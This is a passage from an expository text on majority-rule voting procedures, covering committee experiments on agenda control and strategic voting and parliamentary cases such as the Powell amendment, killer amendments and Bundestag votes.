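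Committees may also pass over the stable option because another seems fairer. In 1984, Eavey and Miller designed an experiment with a few options, only one of which was stable, while a different one paid everybody reasonably well. Committees chose the fair option in eight of ten meetings and the stable one in the other two. Palfrey notes that an earlier experiment by Isaac and Plott could not show whether stability or fairness explained the committees' choices, because its stable option was also the fair one.

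Salant and Goodstein's theory could also explain those ten meetings. When they applied the threshold estimated from their own experiment, exactly two options were stable, the fair one and the one predicted by the usual theory. So members may have stayed with the fair option because they cared about fairness, or because the gains from leaving it were too small to matter to them.

The 15-minute groups provide clearer evidence that people sometimes vote against their own financial interest. In the unusual group, E, the first proposer, waited until time had nearly run out to propose E's own favourite. It would have paid A, B and C each at least 58 cents more than the starting point. A and C still voted no, as did D, and the group kept the starting point. A called letting E win "utterly repulsive", and D described the vote as spite.

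Repetition can also move a group away from the Condorcet winner. Sauermann's *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) used two of Fiorina and Plott's sets of preferences, but had the same committees make several decisions with unchanged preferences. Their choices moved away from the Condorcet winner over the course of the experiment. As in the earlier work, whether a Condorcet winner existed made no noticeable difference.

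This matters because most real committees meet repeatedly. A majority that gets its way at every meeting may be harder to hold together than one that forms for a single meeting, because members can later return favours or punish colleagues.

### The flying club

All these committees could propose whatever they liked. Michael Levine and Plott had earlier belonged to a group with a fixed agenda, a large flying club that was to meet once and choose a fleet of aircraft by majority vote. Plott and Levine explain that earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still strongly disagreed about those. Both men had their own preferences about the fleet and a chance to shape the agenda.

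With 300 fleets, the amendment procedure would take 299 votes. Nine votes are enough if each vote splits the remaining fleets into two roughly equal groups and eliminates one of the groups. Members then have to choose between groups of fleets, and whoever designs the agenda decides which fleets go in each group.

In 1977, Levine and Plott described the club's vote, and they then ran laboratory tests. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they concluded that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". They could not tell from the club's votes whether it had passed over a Condorcet winner, because a few votes between groups of fleets do not compare most pairs of fleets.

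In their model, each voter picks at random from several decision rules when choosing between two groups of options. This makes individual votes hard to predict, but a designer who knows how common each rule is can still estimate how the whole group will vote.

The budget board shows how much the grouping can matter. Its options are L, M and H, and M is the Condorcet winner. Suppose that in the first vote some members judge each side by its best budget, and others by its worst. Any second vote is between two single budgets, and everyone votes for the one they prefer.

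| First vote | Everyone looks at the best | Everyone looks at the worst | Each member is equally likely to do either |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, or L and H | L | M | M 77%, L 23% |
| L, or M and H | M | L | M 50%, L 50% |
| H, or L and M | M | M | M 100% |

In the first row, the two members who like M best always vote for it. The other seven reject it if they are hoping for their favourite, but accept it if they are worried about their last choice. M needs three of those seven votes. In the second row, the outcome depends on the member who ranks the budgets M, L, H. This member votes for L to avoid H, or against L in the hope of getting M.

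A designer who wants L should use the second grouping if members are equally likely to follow either rule. But if each member has only a 30 percent chance of looking at the worst budget, the first grouping is better because it gives L a 65 percent chance of being adopted instead of 30 percent. Strategic voters who know each other's preferences would adopt M under all three groupings, so the designer's power depends on members not looking ahead.

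Plott and Levine wrote that controlling the agenda can be enough to control the decision "within a range of circumstances", but that nobody yet knew the limits of that range.

### Learning to look ahead

In *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, Eckel and Holt (1989) directly tested whether people look ahead when they vote. Their committees followed a fixed series of two-way votes, and an agenda setter who knew whether members voted truthfully or strategically could control the result. Participants voted truthfully at first, but strategic voting became more common as they gained experience.

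Participants were more likely to become strategic if they kept the same preferences from one meeting to the next than if they were told how many people held each set of preferences. In the theory, knowing these numbers is essential, but a member still has to work out what they mean for the later votes. A member who has already seen a favourite win the first vote and lose the second may not need to work this out.

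In *Results on Sophisticated Voting in an Experimental Setting* (1988), Herzberg and Wilson started from the common assumption that legislators and school board members vote strategically. Using a simplified agenda, they also found little evidence for it. Holt and Anderson's *Agendas and Strategic Voting* (1999) describes a classroom exercise in which students vote on which projects to fund under several agendas, then discuss how a different order or a strategic vote could have changed the result.

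People plan ahead even less when they control the timing of proposals. In Dougherty and colleagues' 15-minute groups, a strategic first proposer should wait until the last seconds and then propose their favourite, which a majority would prefer to the starting point. Only one of the 17 first proposers tried this, with the result described above. The instructions neither mentioned this tactic nor ruled it out, so some proposers may never have thought of it and others may have considered it bad manners.

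But participants don't always vote truthfully either. Another of these groups moved from the point (30, 70) to (51, 87), then straight back. Each move needed votes from three of the five members, so at least one person must have voted for both. Unless the two points paid that person the same, one of those votes was for the less profitable point. That vote could have been strategic, a mistake or the result of a change of mind about what was fair.

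Herzberg and Wilson found stronger signs of foresight in 1991, when they charged every member a fee each time a proposal passed. Palfrey explains that a member might then reject an immediate improvement for fear of setting off further changes and fees. Results became more scattered, and some committees never left their poor starting point. Palfrey reads this as evidence that participants considered what their votes would lead to.

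Neither standard assumption, that everyone votes truthfully or that everyone votes strategically, describes these participants well. Under the amendment procedure, the Condorcet winner is adopted in both of those cases but can lose if only some members look ahead.

A mix of strategic and non-strategic members probably does more damage under the successive procedure. Suppose the budget board votes on M, then H, with L as the status quo, and each member independently has a 50 percent chance of being strategic. M passes only if all three members who like H best are strategic, which happens one time in eight. If the board instead uses the amendment procedure, with H against M first, M wins about 77 percent of the time. If no member is strategic, M never passes under the successive procedure and always wins under the amendment procedure. Inexperienced members are therefore a greater risk under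 the successive procedure, at least when the Condorcet winner is voted on early.

These figures are calculated, and testing them would require committees with the same preferences to use both procedures. Hastie planned such a comparison. Some groups would hold a "tournament" between options, much like the amendment procedure, others would accept or reject options one at a time, and a third set would consider all the options together. Hastie also planned to create some preferences by changing participants' attitudes instead of paying them, which would help show whether people vote differently when they care about the options themselves.

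### Deals between members

The theory of strategic voting leaves out deals between voters, but laboratory subjects make them. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions* reports an experiment in which committees voted on a known series of separate proposals. Members formed vote-trading coalitions, which favoured the proposals that came early.

This happened whether the order was fixed in advance or a chair chose it. Chairs used the order to their own advantage, but the other members did little to punish them, partly because chairs returned support more often than ordinary members did.

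Each of these proposals could pass or fail separately, rather than competing to replace one another. The experiment still suggests that a member may vote against their own preference to repay a colleague, without working backwards from the final result. Counting every untruthful vote as strategic in the theorem's sense would therefore overstate how much the members were looking ahead.

### From paid students to real committees

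The main strength of these experiments is that researchers can change one rule while keeping preferences the same. If committees with an all-powerful chair end up 50 units from the Condorcet winner and committees without one end up 8 units away, the rule probably caused the difference. The cause would be harder to identify in a comparison of two parliaments, because their members would differ as well as their rules.

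The same control can fail. In *Decision Costs and Economic Rationality*, Wilson (1989) used several of his own failed designs to examine when an experiment tests the model behind it. Payments can be a weakness because researchers know how much money each participant would earn, but a participant who also cares about fairness, revenge or leaving early has preferences that the payments don't capture. A committee that rejects the Condorcet winner calculated from the payments may therefore have adopted the option that most of its members preferred.

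The choice of participants also limits how well these results apply to legislatures. Dougherty and colleagues' students came mostly from introductory politics classes, could earn at most $18 from the decision, and knew where every member's favourite lay. Legislators have more at stake, often know less about each other's preferences, and have staff, party leaders and years of practice. Since strategic voting grew over just a few meetings in Eckel and Holt's experiment, it could be much more common among legislators.

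## Evidence from parliaments

Public roll-call records show how each legislator voted, but researchers have to infer legislators' preferences, often from those same votes.

### Procedures and voting orders by country

Most European parliaments use the successive procedure. Kleiner and Moldovanu give this summary of a survey that the Norwegian political scientist Bjørn Erik Rasch published in 2000:

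| Procedure | Most extreme proposal first | Some other rule for the order |
|---|---|---|
| Successive | Austria, Denmark, France, Germany, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Slovenia, Spain, European Parliament | Belgium, Czech Republic, Luxembourg, Portugal, Slovakia |
| Amendment | Finland | Sweden, Switzerland, United Kingdom, United States |

An earlier chapter by Rasch, in Döring's *Parliaments and Majority Rule in Western Europe* (1995), covers 18 of these parliaments in more detail. The presiding officer normally proposes the order of voting, and in 14 of the 18 a majority of members can change it. The exceptions are France, Ireland, Italy and the United Kingdom. Only eight parliaments always vote on the status quo last. The others often vote last on the government's bill or a committee's version of it.

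Standing orders tend to be vague about the order of voting. Rasch thinks vagueness suits the successive procedure, because a rigid rule could easily produce a result that most members reject. He also expects few open disputes over the order. A lot of parliaments rarely choose among many proposals, and a presiding officer who wants to avoid defeat will propose an order that the majority can accept.

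Voting on extremes first makes truthful voting safe when preferences are single-peaked, but parliaments define "extreme" differently. Germany's upper house, the Bundesrat, measures it by distance from the status quo. Swiss law almost reverses the order. As Horan describes it, parliament first votes between the proposals that differ least from each other, and works outwards. With a low, a medium and a high budget, the first vote would pair the medium budget with the low or high one, and could eliminate the medium budget, leaving only the two extremes.

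It is uncertain how closely these classifications match daily practice. Rasch warned that parliaments often vote on a bill article by article, which an observer can mistake for the successive procedure. Horan, citing criticism by Schwartz, points out that the 2000 survey was not based on close inspection of actual votes. Norway seems to be a clear case, since its parliament almost never departs from the successive procedure. Ordeshook and Schwartz pointed out that the US Congress is a less clear case.

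Horan gives the example of Congress considering a bill and a substitute for it side by side. Members vote on an amendment to the bill, then on an amendment to the substitute, then between the two resulting versions, and finally between the winner and the status quo. This fits neither textbook procedure, but each vote is still between two single proposals, so truthful voters would adopt the Condorcet winner.

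### What a roll call leaves out

If a parliament amends a bill, it never votes on the unamended bill against the status quo. Without that vote, we cannot know whether the amendment caused the defeat of a bill that could have passed.

The vote on the amendment is also hard to interpret, because sincere and strategic votes look the same in the roll call. A member who votes for the amendment and then against the amended bill may dislike both versions but sincerely think the amended one less bad. Or the member may think the amended version worse and have voted for it because it would be easier to defeat.

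### The Powell amendment

In 1956 the US House of Representatives considered a bill to help states pay for building schools. Adam Clayton Powell, a Democrat from Harlem, proposed an amendment to deny the money to states with segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment by 229 to 197 and then rejected the amended bill by 199 to 227. William Riker, who made the case famous in *Liberalism against Populism* (1982), used these totals. The official tallies, 225–192 and 194–224, are slightly lower, apparently because they leave out members who only announced a position.

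Riker's totals break down as follows:

| Amendment | Amended bill | Members | Preferences, if both votes were truthful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 132 | Amended bill first |
| Yes | No | 97 | No bill, then amended bill, then unamended bill |
| No | Yes | 67 | Unamended bill, then amended bill, then no bill |
| No | No | 130 | Amended bill last |

The dispute is about two of these groups. Many of the 130 who voted no twice were southern Democrats, who opposed the amendment but may have wanted the money. Almost all of the 97 who voted yes and then no were Republicans, who opposed federal aid and may or may not have cared about the amendment.

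If the 132 members who voted yes twice preferred the unamended bill to nothing, then they and the 67 would have given it 199 votes. It needed 214 of the 426, so it would have passed if at least 15 of the 130 had also supported it. The amendment had no real majority if 17 or more of the 97 voted for it only to wreck the bill.

| Among the 130, supporters of the unamended bill over no bill | Among the 97, members who really preferred the unamended bill to the amended one | What the House preferred |
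|---|---|---|
| 13 or fewer | Any number | No bill was the Condorcet winner |
| 15 or more | 15 or fewer | Majority cycle |
| 15 or more | 17 or more | The unamended bill was the Condorcet winner |

(With exactly 14 or 16, one of the comparisons is a tie.) So, depending on the preferences of a few dozen members, the same two votes could have come from a House that adopted its Condorcet winner, one whose majority preferences formed a cycle, or one whose Condorcet winner lost to a manoeuvre.

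The thresholds depend on assumptions about members' preferences. Some of the 132 may have preferred no aid to aid for segregated schools, and each such member would raise the number needed from the 130 by one. Some of the 67 may have favoured the amendment but opposed it to save the bill, and each of them would raise the number needed from the 97.

In *Assuming irrational actors* (2003), a chapter of *Democracy Defended*, Gerry Mackie reviews Riker's two accounts of the defeat of school aid. In the first, Riker held that either there was a genuine cycle or a majority favored school aid but lost because opponents of the aid voted strategically. In the second, he dropped the genuine cycle, revised his claim about strategic voting and gave new estimates of members' preferences.

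Either way, Riker had to explain why the supporters of both aid and desegregation voted for the amendment. If they could see that the amended bill would fail, they were in effect choosing between the unamended bill and no bill, and should have voted no. Riker argued that their constituents would not have forgiven a vote that looked like support for segregation.

Mackie's best evidence against this comes from the following year, when the same issues returned to the House. Legislators who had not voted strategically against the desegregation amendment in 1956 did vote strategically in 1957. Mackie thinks this refutes Riker's second account. It shows that constituents did not make such a vote impossible. But by then members had seen the amended bill fail, and 1957, unlike 1956, was not an election year, so the pressure on them may have been different.

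Other critics disputed the premise that the unamended bill could have passed. Krehbiel and Rivers (1990) modelled the votes as a game among members who did not know each other's preferences, and they questioned whether most southern Democrats had ever supported the bill. John Gilmour also questioned this in a 2001 article on the Powell amendment cycle, subtitled "An Obituary". If they are right, the bill would have failed even without the amendment.

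Later archival work favours Riker on this point. *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* (Finocchiaro and Jenkins, 2006) reports that Evans and colleagues found records of the party whips' canvass before the vote. The whips had listed a substantial number of southern Democrats as supporting the unamended bill or leaning that way, enough for it to pass easily. A promise to a whip commits a member to little, particularly if the member expects the bill to change before the final vote, but the canvass is direct evidence about the comparison that the House never voted on.

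Evans and colleagues conclude that there was a cycle. The canvass alone can't establish that, because it covered only the choice between the unamended bill and no bill. It is also necessary that nearly all of the 97 sincerely favored the amendment. Sincere support is quite plausible, since the great majority of House Republicans voted for the Civil Rights Act of 1957, and someone can oppose federal school aid while thinking that, if it must exist, segregated schools should not get it. But if one in five of the 97 supported the amendment only strategically, the unamended bill was the Condorcet winner.

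### The search for killer amendments

Scholars of Congress call an amendment a *killer* if it causes a bill that previously had majority support to fail. In Finocchiaro and Jenkins' definition, members must expect the unamended bill to beat the status quo, the amended bill to beat the unamended one, and the status quo to beat the amended bill. If all three results reflect members' real preferences, they form a majority cycle. But the amendment can also win because opponents of the bill vote strategically for the amendment, as in the last row of the table above.

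In theory, a killer amendment should never succeed, because the bill's supporters can defeat it by voting strategically themselves. In *Investigating the Incidence of Killer Amendments in Congress* (2003), Jenkins and Munger asked why some succeed anyway. They added two cases from the years after the Civil War, bringing the number of likely killers that scholars had identified to five, including Powell's. All five concerned race. Jenkins and Munger think voters follow this issue easily, which makes it hard for a member to explain a strategic vote to constituents.

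Congress rejected a bill to fund the College of William and Mary after a race-related amendment, then voted on the original version two months later. The second vote gives some evidence of how the original bill would have fared the first time. Researchers rarely get a second vote like that, and even then some members may have changed their minds in between.

Scholars had found the five cases more or less by accident. Finocchiaro and Jenkins therefore searched every House roll call from 1953 to 2004 for bills that the House had amended and then defeated. Many would be ordinary failures, in which an amendment made a bill too strong or too weak for the majority. To separate ordinary failures from the rest, they used NOMINATE, a statistical method that places members on a map according to how they vote. On each roll call, a "cutting line" divides the members predicted to vote yes from those predicted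 to vote no.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins compared the angles of the cutting lines for the amendment and the final bill. If the angles were about the same, the same issue divided the House both times, and they ruled the case out, because there can be no cycle, and hence no killer amendment, when voting is truthful and preferences are single-peaked on one dimension. If the angles differed a lot, the amendment probably introduced a second issue that split the bill's supporters. They then examined each remaining case using historical evidence.

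Finocchiaro and Jenkins found five likely killer amendments in 52 years, four of them previously unknown. The fifth is presumably Powell's, the only case already known from that period. John Wilkerson (1999) had instead started with amendments that members themselves called killers in the Congresses of 1993 to 1996. None of the five successful cases known before Finocchiaro and Jenkins' search came from those years.

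So killer amendments that work seem to be very rare, although the searches have gaps. A bill's managers may withdraw it once they see that an amendment has ruined it, leaving no final defeat to find. Or they may use the rules to keep the amendment from coming up. NOMINATE's map also assumes truthful voting, but the cases being sought may involve strategic votes. And because the search looks for two issues, it deliberately excludes killer amendments that work by combining the two ends of a single line to defeat the middle.

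### Both ends against the middle

When voting on pension reform, for example, the Swiss chamber that represents the cantons could keep the existing system, adopt a moderate reform, or adopt a radical one that would make pensions fully individual. Under the existing system, a married woman's benefits depended mainly on her husband's contributions. (There were two moderate proposals, which Kleiner and Moldovanu treat as one.) The radical reform beat the moderate one by 24 to 19, and then lost to the status quo by 13 to 30.

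If preferences were single-peaked, anyone who preferred the radical reform to the moderate one also preferred it to the status quo. Truthful voters would therefore have given the radical reform at least 24 votes the second time. At least 11 members must have voted for it only to eliminate the moderate reform.

Martin Senti, who studied the case in 1998, concluded that the moderate reform was the Condorcet winner. The vote totals are consistent with his conclusion. The 13 members who stayed with the radical reform would also have preferred the moderate one to the status quo, so it needed only nine more of the 43 votes to beat the status quo. If the 11 strategic voters had voted sincerely, the moderate reform would have beaten the radical one by 30 to 13.

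All of this depends on preferences being single-peaked. Eleven members voting truthfully would have produced the same totals if they had ranked the status quo first, the radical reform second and the moderate reform last. Senti argued that preferences here were single-peaked, which makes this a stronger case than Powell's, where there were two separate issues.

A strategic move of this kind backfired in Sweden. Parliament, which then had two chambers, was deciding how much to give the national riflemen's association. The options were 500,000 crowns, 470,000 crowns or nothing. The disputed 30,000 crowns was for riflemen aged 12 to 15. Bjurulf and Niemi (1978) concluded that 470,000 was the Condorcet winner.

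Each chamber voted first between the two extremes, zero and 500,000, and then between the winner and 470,000. This order would have been safe in a single chamber, but if the chambers disagreed, all the members would vote jointly between the two chambers' choices. In one chamber, the Social Democrats' favourite, zero, lost the first vote. Then 36 of their 39 members abstained, and 500,000 beat 470,000 by 37 to 32. The other chamber had chosen zero, so the joint vote was between the extremes, and 500,000 won by 197 to 168.

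The Social Democrats ended up with their last choice. If six of the 36 had voted for 470,000, it would have won in that chamber by 38 to 37 and gone to the joint vote against the option of spending nothing. If Bjurulf and Niemi are right about the preferences, it would have won there too.

### Stem cells in the Bundestag

In 2008 the German parliament, the Bundestag, revised its law on stem-cell research. The existing law allowed scientists to import 40 cell lines, all developed before 2002. Members could ban the research, keep the law unchanged, move the cutoff date to 2007 (which would allow about 500 lines) or remove the restrictions. The parties let their members vote as they liked.

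The Bundestag customarily votes on the most extreme proposals first, so it started with full liberalisation, which failed by 126 to 443. The ban failed by 118 to 442. The later deadline then beat the existing law by 346 to 228.

Kleiner and Moldovanu had each member's votes. There are eight ways to vote on three questions, but only four are consistent with truthful voting and single-peaked preferences. Of the 546 members who voted for one side or the other every time, 539 followed one of those four patterns:

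| Apparent favourite | Members |
|---|---|
| Ban | 115 |
| Existing law | 97 |
| Later deadline | 211 |
| Full liberalisation | 116 |

The median member of the 539 favoured the later deadline. That deadline was the Condorcet winner if these are the members' true favourites and their preferences were single-peaked.

A different order could have changed the result. Suppose the Bundestag had voted on the later deadline first, then on full liberalisation, then on the ban, with the existing law remaining if all three failed. If those 539 members had voted truthfully, the later deadline would have failed by 211 to 328. Its supporters would then have had to choose between full liberalisation and the existing law. If at least 154 of the 211 preferred full liberalisation, it would have passed. Otherwise, the existing law would have survived. We can't tell which, because the Bundestag never voted between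 those two options.

The close fit with truthful voting is limited evidence that members voted truthfully. A member who favoured full liberalisation but voted against it, then for the later deadline, would still have matched one of the four patterns and would appear in the wrong row of the table. The order of the votes also gave members no reason to vote this way, so strategic members should have voted truthfully too. The parties' known positions give some independent support for truthful voting. Of the 54 Liberals, 47 voted as supporters of full liberalisation would, and 33 of the 48 Greens voted as supporters of a ban would.

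Kleiner and Moldovanu see a similar pattern in 200 US congressional votes that Krishna Ladha collected. In 1977 the Senate considered how far below the minimum wage employers could pay tipped workers, voting on the largest reduction first. A reduction of 50 percent failed by 42 to 46 and one of 40 percent by 42 to 47, but one of 30 percent passed by 81 to 7. Support grew as the proposals became more moderate, without the sudden collapse seen in the Swiss vote. Ladha chose the 200 votes from more than 8,000 because each belonged to a comparable series on one issue, so we can't infer from them how Congress usually behaves.

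Most systematic studies have found little strategic voting in legislatures. One common explanation is that parties or constituents prevent it. Another is that members anticipate the votes when they draft their proposals, so they have nothing to gain from misrepresenting their preferences when they vote. Kleiner and Moldovanu add that under a suitable voting order, truthful and strategic voting are the same. Members may then compete over the order instead. *Manipulation and strategic voting in the Norwegian parliament* (Rasch 1987) gives an example of how a member could manipulate the order, but stresses that researchers can easily miss such manoeuvres.

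### Berlin, Bonn and Brexit

On 20 June 1991, the Bundestag had to decide where the parliament and government of reunited Germany would sit. Kleiner and Moldovanu use this decision as an example of the successive procedure failing to adopt the likely Condorcet winner, which they identify as Bonn. But the last vote put Bonn directly against Berlin, and Berlin won by 338 to 320. This result is hard to reconcile with their description, since there was no later vote to give members a reason to vote strategically.

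A compromise may have a better claim to being the Condorcet winner. It would have put parliament in Berlin and the government in Bonn. It was first on the list and failed by 147 to 489, but members who accept only their favourite would reject a compromise in the first vote even if they preferred it to the other city. If all of Bonn's 320 supporters preferred it to Berlin, it needed only ten of Berlin's supporters to beat Berlin. It would also have had to beat Bonn, and members never voted on the compromise against either city alone. Putting it in one of the last two places on the list would have given it a fair chance.

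In March 2019, when the British House of Commons was deadlocked over leaving the European Union, it tried to learn more about its members' views by letting them vote yes or no on each of eight options on one ballot paper. All eight failed, though a customs union came within ten votes of passing.

There may still have been a Condorcet winner. On the budget board, all three budgets would fail such a vote if members approved only their favourites, although M is the Condorcet winner. The Commons ballots record how each member voted on each option, but not which of two approved or two rejected options the member preferred. A member who wanted a second referendum might also have voted against a customs union only to keep a referendum possible.
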